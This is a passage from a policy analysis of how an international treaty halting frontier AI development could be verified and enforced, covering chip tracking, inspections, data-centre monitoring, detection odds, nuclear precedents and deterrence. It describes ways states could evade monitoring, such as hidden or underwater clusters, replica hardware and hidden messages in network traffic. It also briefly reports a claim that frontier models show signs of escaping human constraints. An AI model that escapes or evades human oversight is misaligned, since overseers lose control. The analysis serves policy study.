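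The method cannot locate chips in a warehouse or on a ship, because they cannot reply, and anyone who interferes with the network or controls a server may be able to falsify the timing. A treaty would add a problem of trust. Nvidia's version relies on servers that Nvidia runs, and China would be unlikely to accept an American company's word about American chips. Each side would therefore need its own servers near the other's data centres.

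A cruder alternative is for inspectors to choose a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective, though nobody yet uses it for export controls. It should not disrupt a data centre much, since operators already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 chips found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. Like the timing method, however, this method shows only where a chip is.

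### Looking for data centres from outside

States can also search from outside a country, without its permission, using their own satellites, signals intelligence and other surveillance. Diplomats call these methods *national technical means*. Satellites have monitored arms treaties since the 1970s, and large data centres are easy to spot.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how much commercial and free images can show about two sites. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of a 100-megawatt data centre were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines, though the company had been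 offered permits for 15. It began removing turbines after the public complained, and by October 2025 a satellite image showed 12.

These cases are encouraging for a treaty because in both, outsiders with modest resources found that a company's claims or conduct did not match the facts. But the sites' locations were already known. The Federation of American Scientists study concludes that images are good for following construction, much weaker for monitoring a finished building, and poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. The study covered sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and even at that size, power estimates are imprecise. Epoch's method of counting cooling equipment put Colossus between 200 and 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

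Smaller data centers are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what would be visible at three sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, if nobody tried to hide the site.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Seen from above | Seen in electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers on an oddly small building | A steady load, like that of a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine |
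| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket | One of perhaps thousands of similar data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | One of millions of medium-sized customers |

A cluster just above the MIRI draft's limit would draw about 16 kilowatts, less than a fifth of the smallest load in the table.

The 10-megawatt threshold comes mostly from a test of one open-source program that recognises data centres in images. The program identified every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The test was small, and it does not show how many factories and warehouses the program would wrongly flag in a search of a whole continent. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. Electricity records could help them, but only if the local utility provides accurate data, which a government running a covert project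 would prevent.

For these reasons, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers. Inspectors can use an image to decide which building to visit, and trying to hide a building from satellites creates more witnesses. Estimating how likely all these methods are to expose a covert project before it succeeds is harder than determining whether the tools exist.

### Inspectors on the site

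The most familiar method is on-site inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as ready for use now, although it is labour-intensive and occasional visits leave long gaps. Stationing inspectors at a site permanently would close the gaps, and the United States and the Soviet Union once did this.

The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20. The Votkinsk factory that had assembled it continued to assemble a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. From 1988 to 2001, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gates day and night. They could examine any vehicle large enough to carry the banned missile, X-ray railcars and open a few missile canisters each year. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

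American inspectors at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk had no general right to walk around the plant. They learned what they needed by inspecting what passed through the gate, and the Soviet Union kept most of its manufacturing secrets. Similar inspections at data centres could track racks of chips, which are bulky and have to be moved by road. But they could miss a trained model, because it can be sent out over a cable.

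Other precedents show how inspections can fail. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons, concentrated on the facilities that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. It has since drawn on a much wider range of information about each country. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, alleging that they smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels. Inspectors who only read serial numbers could miss such a substitution even when they are on site. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and confirm the identity of the people who meet them.

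Inspectors could use cameras to monitor sites between visits. The IAEA already does this at nuclear facilities, with cameras in containers that reveal tampering. Video is cheaper than a resident team, but AI can now generate convincing live video of a room that does not exist. An inspector on a video call would therefore ask staff to do something unpredictable, such as open a particular rack.

### Checking what the chips are doing

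Even if inspectors have found every large collection of chips, they still need to check what those chips are doing, which is called chip-use verification. A halt treaty can use a blunt method. If nobody can confirm what a cluster is for, the MIRI draft would require the owner to switch it off, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a dependable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point.

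Most of the more sophisticated verification tools exist so that permitted work can continue. A treaty that required data centres to shut down would be much easier to verify than one that allowed chatbots and medical research, but far fewer governments would sign it.

**Recording what goes in and out.** One design does for data what the inspectors at Votkinsk did for missiles. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway through which all of a data centre's traffic with the outside world would have to pass. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The procedure would run as follows:

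1. Inspectors make sure that no other connection leaves the building.
2. The gateway overwrites spare fields in each packet of data and evens out the timing, since either could carry a hidden message.
3. It calculates a hash of the packet's contents and sends only the hash to the inspectors, with a time stamp.
4. The operator keeps the original data.
5. Later, an auditor picks hashes and demands the originals, which go to a secure computing facility. The operator cannot substitute other data, because the hashes would no longer match.
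6. The facility re-runs the declared work to see whether it really produces the recorded output, and then checks whether the work was permitted.

The design is meant for an operator and inspectors who distrust each other. Passive optical splitters let the operator see everything sent to the inspectors, so the two sides never have to trust the same processor in the gateway. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals theirs, so neither can steer the result.

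Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would cover only steps 2 and 3. They leave sealing the building and re-running the work to others. The gateway is meant to stop the results of a forbidden computation from getting out unnoticed, but it does not prevent the computation itself. This is useful as long as a secret model is worth little to anyone while it stays inside.

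**Taps between the chips.** Taps deeper inside the data centre could observe the computation more directly. But according to Baker and colleagues, the links between individual chips carry around a terabyte a second, so a tap there would fill an ordinary hard drive almost at once and could keep only random samples. Engineers would also have to redesign some of the data centre's most advanced hardware to fit such taps. Taps between whole servers are easier to install but reveal less. Nobody has a complete method for confirming from this traffic that a cluster did the declared work and nothing else.

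An inspector could verify a developer's training record by re-running randomly chosen parts of it. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so the inspector could pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them on trusted chips and check that the result matches the second. If a share *f* of the record is false and the inspector checks *n* random pieces, the chance of finding at least one false piece is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1% of the record false, 300 checks would find a problem about 95% of the time. Sampling can therefore catch large falsifications with relatively few checks, but it is poor at catching small ones.

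Honestly reported results may also not match exactly when a computation is rerun, because chips can round numbers differently each time. Baker and colleagues think engineers can remove this variation when a finished model is answering questions, and measure it well enough during training. They worry more about forged records, because researchers have tested the defences against forgery only in limited experiments.

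**Power meters.** Re-running samples can confirm the declared work, but it cannot reveal work that the operator left out. To detect undeclared work, inspectors could use power meters to estimate how much computing the chips did in total and compare the estimate with the declarations.

A data centre running 10,000 H100s for 30 days at half their peak speed would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the operator declares only 1.0 × 10^25, more than a fifth of the expected operations are unaccounted for, enough for a training run three times the size of the smallest the MIRI draft bans. But an honest operator whose chips ran at 39% of peak speed would report the same figure, and real workloads run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of peak. Even an 8% error in the estimated total would be enough to hide a training run at the treaty's limit.

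Measuring each chip's power use would reduce the uncertainty but require making and installing millions of sensors. Using one sensor per rack would be cheaper but less exact. A shortfall would probably prompt an inquiry. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and demand a temporary shutdown only in extreme cases.

The most precise evidence would come from the chips themselves. Many already have *secure boot*, which is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved software. That software could sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model, and count the certificates so that nobody could discard one unnoticed. In a stronger version, chips would slow down or stop unless they regularly received permission to continue, which would make a hidden data centre useless.

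Developers have already released a limited version of the certificates, but the security they rely on is weak. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's related technologies. These products were built to stop criminals and competitors, but a treaty would need them to withstand a government that owned the chips and might control the company that designed them.

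Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws after production. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped worldwide in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Chips that need permission to run also let whoever grants it shut down another country's computers. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown, which reduces the danger of abuse but might let a single ally of the cheating country block it.

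### Employees and informants

Large AI projects involve many people. The published credits list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues would set up a formal whistleblowing programme so that people working on these projects could report violations.

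Companies would send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the inspectors control, because a government could monitor the phones and computers people would use to contact an ordinary hotline. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not reveal who had reported something. Each employee could read the company's declarations about their own work and privately say whether they were true. Rewards and asylum might encourage people to speak. The American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines they help to bring in, paid out about $600 million in 2023.

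Interviews may expose violations even when employees want to hide them, because hundreds of people would struggle to keep a false story consistent. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for these interviews, since governments could easily abuse them.

These methods need no new technology and could start soon after a treaty came into force. They also protect the technical checks, because tampering with sensors or chips takes skilled people who might talk. But nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its team carefully and threatened the team members' families. As AI does more of the engineering, fewer people will probably know enough to report a violation. Construction crews and electricians would still be needed, and they might notice a hidden building even if they didn't know what ran inside it.

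Spying is the only layer of verification that works without the other side's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. This is reassuring for a treaty between the United States and China, since each has a strong motive to watch the other. Smaller countries would mostly have to rely on what one of the two told them.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

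An inspector with full access can steal anything from a model's weights to a training method that fits on a single page. Records of how the model is used may also include patients' medical details or a government's classified intelligence. The risks are greater at military data centres, and a government with a secret AI project would want to keep inspectors out of that site too.

A list of data centres could also serve as a list of targets, a problem that inspection also raised in 1946. Baker and colleagues are less worried about this, because the United States and the Soviet Union later told each other where their nuclear bases were. By then, however, each could retaliate after an attack, and Stalin had no such protection in 1946. A government that sees AI as decisive and thinks it is behind may feel closer to Stalin's position.

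The general solution is to let inspectors run tests on the data without seeing it. In a *trusted cluster*, the inspecting side would supply and operate the computers so that it could trust the results. The inspected side would control the doors and cables. It could load a complete model, let the agreed tests run and make sure that only a short result came out, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". A one-word result is too short to leak the model's weights, which may fill a terabyte. Trusted clusters are still a proposal, and governments would have to build them.

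Confidential computing is meant to achieve the same thing inside a chip. Each side supplies encrypted information, and only a program that both have approved can read it. Companies including Nvidia and Google have announced or built versions, and the British AI Security Institute has used the technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic. The pilot was a useful demonstration, but the two parties broadly trusted each other, so it does not show that the chips could resist a hostile state.

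Mathematical methods called *zero-knowledge proofs* could remove the need to trust the hardware. They show that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. The obstacle is the amount of computation they require. In one experiment, a chip took 803 seconds to prove that a fairly small language model had produced its output correctly. The same kind of chip, running the same model without proofs, generated 668 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. From these figures, Baker and colleagues estimate that proofs take about 500,000 times as much computation, so one second of ordinary work would take nearly six days to prove. The estimate is rough and dates from early 2025, when the field was improving quickly. The proofs also hid the model's weights but not its design, which companies guard too.

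Re-running a small sample of the work is far cheaper than re-running all of it, so most practical schemes do this in a protected place and accept some uncertainty. Storing the necessary records would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model. Choosing the auditor is harder. Human auditors can follow up a suspicion, but they remember what they have read. An AI auditor could also follow up a suspicion, and its memory could then be wiped. But both governments would have to trust that model, which is awkward under a treaty that exists because nobody can vouch for what advanced models will do.

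### What could be ready, and when

A government that wanted to start verifying compliance next year could use inspectors, cameras, interviews and its own intelligence services. It could also examine shipping records and, if Nvidia's system works as planned, check the location of newer chips. Tools that would let inspectors distinguish permitted from forbidden work without learning secrets are much further from being ready.

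Baker and colleagues give no date for when the verification devices would be ready. They propose building the devices and running pilot programmes, then inviting the world's best attackers to break them before mass-producing them. In early 2025, they found that most of the problems that need solving were receiving little or no research. Grants for one leading family of designs, which combines network taps with tamper-resistant enclosures, came to $4.1 million in 2024, about the price of 140 H100s. More money might shorten the work considerably, but it could not guarantee that a device would withstand a determined government.

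A treaty signed soon would therefore have to be stricter than its drafters might like. Large clusters would have to stay off unless inspectors could confirm what they were being used for, and owners could turn more of them back on as the verification tools improved. Arms control usually works in the opposite order, with parties starting from modest limits and tightening them as trust grows. Under this treaty, the burden on companies and users would be heaviest at the start.

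## Whether a hidden project would be caught in time

Inspectors can catch a violator too late. If they find a secret enrichment plant before it has made enough uranium for a bomb, they can remove the danger by closing it, but if they find a secret data centre a week after it has finished training a dangerous model, copies of the weights may already be stored elsewhere. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes detection at that stage as information rather than a warning.

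*Timely detection* means finding a violation before it produces an irreversible result. Inspectors need time *d* to notice something suspicious and time *c* to confirm it, and governments then take time *r* to respond. If the covert project needs time *b* to reach its irreversible result, the treaty works only when *d* + *c* + *r* is less than *b*.

That result could be a finished model, but it could also be a training method short enough to memorise, or a model so good at AI research that its owner no longer needs to recruit scientists. Nuclear inspectors also have to decide what counts as too late. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the IAEA tries to catch any diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium, its estimate of what one bomb requires, and that critics think a bomb could take far less. An AI treaty has a vaguer target, because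 nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### How fast hidden chips could train a model

Whether a hidden project would be caught in time depends largely on how many chips escape monitoring. In a post answering the objection that countries would cheat, a researcher at MIRI guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go unmonitored, but added that nobody knows. Owners might hide chips before the treaty began, or pool large numbers of gaming cards.

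If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40% of its peak, a run of *C* FLOP on *N* chips takes *C* ÷ (*N* × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 6 days | 58 days |

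Even the smallest hidden stock could train a model larger than the MIRI draft allows in three days. Dozens of models that size already exist, so this would not be a catastrophe in itself, and larger runs matter more. To complete 10^26 FLOP, a project would have to stay hidden for most of a year with 10,000 chips, but for less than a week with 500,000. A treaty could probably survive the low end of the guess, but at the high end it would fail unless someone found the chips before training began. The MIRI draft assumes faster chips, which would cut every time in the table by a factor of two and a half.

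The high end of the guess overstates the danger from any single project, because it counts every hidden chip in the world. One project would have to gather those chips in one place or train across many sites, and the draft bans research into training across many sites. The low end becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. If the project's algorithms kept cutting the compute requirement to a third each year, then after two years 10,000 chips could match today's 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month.

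Scher and colleagues based their schedule for registering chips on similar arithmetic. Governments would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth day and above 100 by the hundredth, and would have two years to reach the rest. On the draft's figures, 1,000 chips need about 12 days to reach the 10^24 limit, so registration on the tenth day would come just in time. The same holds at most other sizes, but only if owners report their chips or leave evidence of them, and a government hiding chips would do neither.

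A country that wanted to cheat might not need to train in secret. It could develop its methods on a small hidden cluster, then expel the inspectors and seize the large data centres it had declared. Other governments would notice at once, but a million chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that allowing AI chips to exist leaves this weakness. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the AI services that the draft tries to preserve. Scher and colleagues hope that strong verification and a credible threat of enforcement will be enough.

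### Where the chips could come from

Smuggling has already moved many chips to places that do not appear in their makers' records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. The upper figure is twice the high end of the MIRI guess. Sales records show only the first buyer, and inspections can fail too, as the charges in the Super Micro case suggest.

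Chinese authorities could probably find many of the chips smuggled into China, and a government that wanted the treaty to work could declare them. But if it wanted to cheat, it would have a stock of chips that Washington could not locate.

A covert project of a given size would nevertheless be easier to conceal in the United States, which has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If 500,000 H100-equivalents went missing from Chinese industry, companies would feel the shortage, but American industry could absorb the same loss more easily. On this count, China has at least as much reason to worry about cheating as the United States does, although American critics of a treaty talk mostly about Chinese cheating.

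The MIRI post predicts that the number of hidden chips will fall over time as they wear out, though its author knows of no good estimate of how long that takes. It may take a long time. If 0.45% of chips need replacing each year, as in the study of 1,056 chips, about 98% of a hidden stock would still work after five years. Heavy use and age might raise the failure rate, but a treaty should not depend on that.

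### Where a project could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is trying to hide them, although they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The largest hidden stocks, which leave the least time to catch a project, are therefore also the hardest to keep secret.

A hidden project might be caught partly because of the power it needs. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think burying the transmission lines for such a site would take a long time and would be visible from space. They would also send inspectors into aluminium smelters, which use as much electricity, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. But a state might avoid the grid altogether,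 since the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate more than enough power.

A state might also try to hide a project on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules. Cold water would make cooling easy, and existing undersea cables carry far more power than the site would need. Repairs are the main obstacle, because technicians often have to unplug a part or clean a connector by hand. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour.

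A rich state could install many spares and accept long delays. It would still need large pressure vessels, which only the 14 to 17 countries that build full-sized submarines can readily make, and one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships able to lay the power cable. Teague and colleagues conclude that satellites and ship tracking would have the best chance of detecting the project during construction, because the heat of a working site would probably not show at the surface. They think a state would be more likely to choose an underground site or a disguised factory, where Baker and colleagues also expect inspectors to struggle if the owner keeps secrets well.

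### The odds of a real alarm and a false one

Nobody has measured how often the available methods would expose a covert project, so the following figures are only illustrative. Suppose informants, intercepted messages and searches for suspicious buildings each have a 20% chance of exposing it in a given year. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%, in the first year. Over two years it is 1 − 0.8^6, or 74%.

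Spread evenly over the year, those odds give about a 41% chance of exposing a 290-day training run before it ends, but only about a 1% chance for a six-day run. Most of the chance of stopping a large project therefore comes in the months before training, when its owner gathers chips, prepares a building and hires people.

But these channels, like the layers of verification, would be only partly independent. If all three succeeded or failed together, the combined chance of detection would stay at 20% in one year and 36% in two. Even if they were fully independent, each would need a yearly chance of about 54% for the three together to reach 90%. The IAEA aims for 90% to 95% for the most sensitive nuclear material, but that target applies to checks at declared sites. Baker found no comparable process that would let the IAEA reliably find undeclared sites.

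Sensitive searches also raise false alarms. If one of 1,000 sites is breaking the rules, a method that flags 95% of violators and 2% of innocent sites would flag about 20 innocent sites and, most likely, the guilty one. Only about 5% of its alarms would be real. A thousand sites is a realistic number. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some far above 10 megawatts. Perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centres exceed 0.1 megawatts, and the same method applied to 20,000 of them would flag about 400 innocent sites.

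A second, independent check with the same error rates would raise the share of alarms that are real from about 5% to 69%. It therefore makes sense to follow a cheap search with a visit, as long as the visit comes quickly. Experience with nuclear and chemical inspections gives little reason to expect that. At the end of 2021 the IAEA was still working out whether 60 of the 132 countries under its strongest rules had undeclared nuclear material or activities. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors go anywhere in a member country at short notice, with no right of refusal, yet no government has ever asked for such an inspection. If members of an AI treaty were equally reluctant, the delay for confirmation, *c*, would use up most of the warning time.

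### Why research is harder to police

A cheat needs far fewer chips for research than for training a frontier model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to their original papers and estimated the computing power used in each paper's experiments. About two-thirds of the improvements took less than 16 H100s could supply, so the MIRI draft's limit on undeclared chips would have prevented only about a third. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and 16 H100s could repeat them all in under two hours.

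These figures probably understate how much compute research needs. Barnett counted only what the papers reported, which leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work to confirm that an idea helps large models. The study also excludes post-training. The compute used in experiments was also rising fast, and if the trend continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. Researchers who have plenty of chips use them freely, though, and would learn to use fewer under a ban.

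The treaty has some leverage because new methods need large tests. A secret team that finds a promising method will want to try it on a big cluster, where checks against the draft's list of approved techniques could expose it. But a team with its own hidden chips can avoid monitored clusters. In a year, 10,000 H100s, the low end of the MIRI guess, could run more than 12,000 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each. A treaty might survive that many hidden chips if algorithms stood still, but they are enough for a serious research laboratory working to improve algorithms.

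MIRI's answer was to watch the few scientists with the skills to advance frontier AI. By the post's rough estimate, progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 stopped. The compute needed for a given ability would then fall only about 6-fold in five years, instead of 243-fold at the present rate of 3-fold a year. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects criminal penalties to cut the world's total effort to between 1% and 10% of what it was, though he calls the estimate speculative. The estimate also applies better to the average researcher than to the few whom a government orders to continue.

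All this assumed that people drive the research. The MIRI post states this assumption and warns that verification would become harder if AI took over. By late 2026 this shift was well under way. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, though they are less sure how much this will speed up the growth of AI's abilities. Scher argues that once AI can do the research, a covert project needs only computing power. If one copy of a capable model fits on 16 H100s, a hidden stock of 10,000 could run about 600 copies, each working on many tasks at once. Inspectors could not detect these copies through family members or travel records, and no copy would be moved by conscience to call a hotline.

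Automation therefore weakens every defence that relies on people, and makes the independence assumed in the detection example less plausible. Scher suggests allowing chips to run only approved models, screening what people ask those models to do, and limiting how much computer code is used to train new ones. Such monitoring would meet fewer moral and legal objections than surveillance of scientists. But it works only on chips that inspectors have found, so it would not stop someone running a stolen copy of a capable model on a hidden cluster. Scher calls the secret data centre the hardest problem.

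Known companies are much easier to monitor than hidden projects. Resident auditors could question staff, and software could scan a laboratory's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect its trade secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with such access could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That is probably right for laboratories the inspectors already visit, but the argument doesn't apply to sites they don't know about.

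### Estimating what a cheat could achieve

Under a halt treaty, governments would gradually lose track of what a covert project could do. Some people have suggested that the international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project to find out. It would get only as many chips as a violator could plausibly have hidden. Its progress would show how low the treaty's limits needed to be and how urgently inspectors should act on an alarm.

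The MIRI post reaches no conclusion about this. A shadow project would in some ways resemble a company paying hackers to test its defences, but if it succeeded, it might produce the very model or method that the treaty exists to prevent, not just a list of weaknesses to repair. The uncertainty it was meant to reduce would also remain, because a project with 10,000 chips would give a very different warning from one with 500,000, and nobody would know which to believe.

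A shadow project makes most sense early on and at small scale, for example to measure how fast algorithms improve when researchers have only a few hundred chips. Its organisers would have to stop well before it produced dangerous abilities, even though they could not reliably predict when that would happen.

### How earlier treaties fared against cheats

The nuclear record is better than sceptics often suppose. Baker reviewed three families of agreements: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest widely used verification system in each family had no known major failure. For instance, a network of about 300 sensors built for the test ban detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. Seven countries are thought to have sought nuclear weapons while bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but none acquired them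 while still a member, as North Korea withdrew before it did so.

The record has large gaps because few countries have seriously tested the strongest verification systems, and nobody can count violations that have stayed secret. The known cases also unfolded slowly, since making bomb material takes years. An inspector who needed three years to uncover a weapons programme could still be in time. Inspectors looking for a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips might have only a month.

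Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under the IAEA's older, weaker agreements. Iraq came closest to a bomb, and did some of the work in buildings next to those that inspectors were visiting. The full extent of its program became known only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Baker traces the gap in the rules to negotiators' assumptions two decades earlier that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, that few countries could master the technology, that nobody would accept more intrusive inspections, and that there was no good way to search for such plants anyway. Governments strengthened the rules afterwards, but each country had to ratify the change separately. If an AI treaty started with similar assumptions, governments might not get a second chance to fix it.

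The Soviet biological weapons programme is the more disturbing precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected otherwise but could not prove it. Western governments grasped the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

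The Soviet project gives reason to doubt that a large covert AI project would soon leak. It was bigger than any AI laboratory, and even a fatal accident did not expose it. However, its staff had no protected way to talk to inspectors, and there were no inspectors to follow up a rumour. According to Daley, this was partly because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so inspectors would have had to enter ordinary factories full of commercial secrets. A large AI cluster is easier to recognise than a fermenter, but it is about as hard to tell from outside what it is doing.

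How much doubt to accept is ultimately a political decision, as the talks on banning nuclear tests showed. In early 1963 seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side would need to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both figures reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate and how much spying it feared, rather than seismology. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that summer left underground tests legal.

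Daley expects the same dispute over AI. Negotiators would have to agree on how large a secret training run the treaty must be able to catch, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents could portray every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible. Greater certainty would also require inspectors to see more secrets, which would give the other side a better reason to refuse. Joint trials before the negotiations could narrow the disagreement by showing what each method detects and which secrets it exposes, but a president would still have to decide whether a 49% chance of catching a cheat within a year is enough.

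## Whether states would join, comply and enforce

A 49% chance of catching a cheat within a year could be more than enough to deter a government or far too low, depending on how much it would gain by cheating and how much it would lose if caught.

### When cheating pays

Let *G* be the gain from cheating undetected, *P* the penalty if others catch the cheat, and *d* the chance that they do so in time. A government that cheats can expect (1 − *d*)*G* − *dP*, compared with nothing if it complies. Complying is the better choice when *dP* is larger than (1 − *d*)*G*, which rearranges to:

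*d* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *P*)

A harsh penalty can make up for weak inspection. To deter cheating, inspectors need a more than 80% chance of catching it if the gain is four times the penalty, but only a more than 20% chance if the penalty is four times the gain.

The same condition gives the minimum penalty for each chance of detection. The chances below are the illustrative ones from the discussion of covert projects.

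| Covert project | Chance of catching it in time | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-day training run | 1% | 99 times the gain |
| A year's work, if informants, intercepts and searches succeed or fail together | 20% | 4 times the gain |
| 290-day training run | 41% | 1.4 times the gain |
| Two years' work, if the three methods are independent | 74% | A third of the gain |

Ordinary penalties might deter the slower projects. But if a government thinks the prize is lasting dominance over its rivals, nobody can threaten it with a penalty 99 times as large. The threat of punishment can't deter a six-day run, so a treaty has to prevent anyone from hiding enough chips to attempt one.

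*P* is also the penalty the cheat expects, which may be much smaller than the one in the treaty. Suppose the treaty prescribes a penalty worth four times the gain, but the cheat expects only a one-in-four chance that other states will impose it. The expected penalty then equals the gain, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 20% to 50%.

Fear of the other side can also raise *G*. If a government suspects its rival of cheating, a secret project offers it protection from losing the race as well as a chance of winning. Verification therefore also removes one of the main reasons to cheat, by reassuring an honest government that its rival is honest.

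### What leaders believe about the danger

All this assumes that a state would benefit from cheating successfully. If a leader believes that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, *G* is negative, and cheating would be a mistake even if nobody ever found out, so inspections aren't needed to deter that leader from building it.

Most leaders are probably unsure. Let *x* be the chance that the project ends in disaster for its builder, *W* the value of success and *L* the loss from disaster. The expected gain from cheating is then *G* = (1 − *x*)*W* − *xL*, which is negative when *x* exceeds *W* ÷ (*W* + *L*). If disaster is four times as bad as success is good, a 20% risk removes the incentive to cheat. With the same ratio and the 10% risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues cite, *G* is half of *W*. If the penalty equals *W*, inspectors would then need a 33% chance of catching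 the cheat to deter it, instead of 50%. A much lower risk would deter a leader who thinks extinction is far more than four times as bad as success is good.

So the amount of verification a treaty needs depends partly on how dangerous leaders believe superintelligence is. But that belief deters them only from building superintelligence itself. The MIRI draft also forbids far weaker models, and a government that was terrified of superintelligence could still want a secret model that was excellent at cyberattacks. *G* stays positive for that project.

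Each government must also believe that the other fears superintelligence. An American president who thinks Beijing sees it as a prize will expect Beijing to cheat, and may conclude that a careful American project is less dangerous than relying on a treaty.

Leaders' public statements are some evidence of what they believe, though leaders also use them to bargain. President Trump appears to think the prize for winning at AI is very large. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. In the same appearance, Trump worried that the technology "may be too super" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

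Three days before that meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). In it, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and could even threaten human survival.

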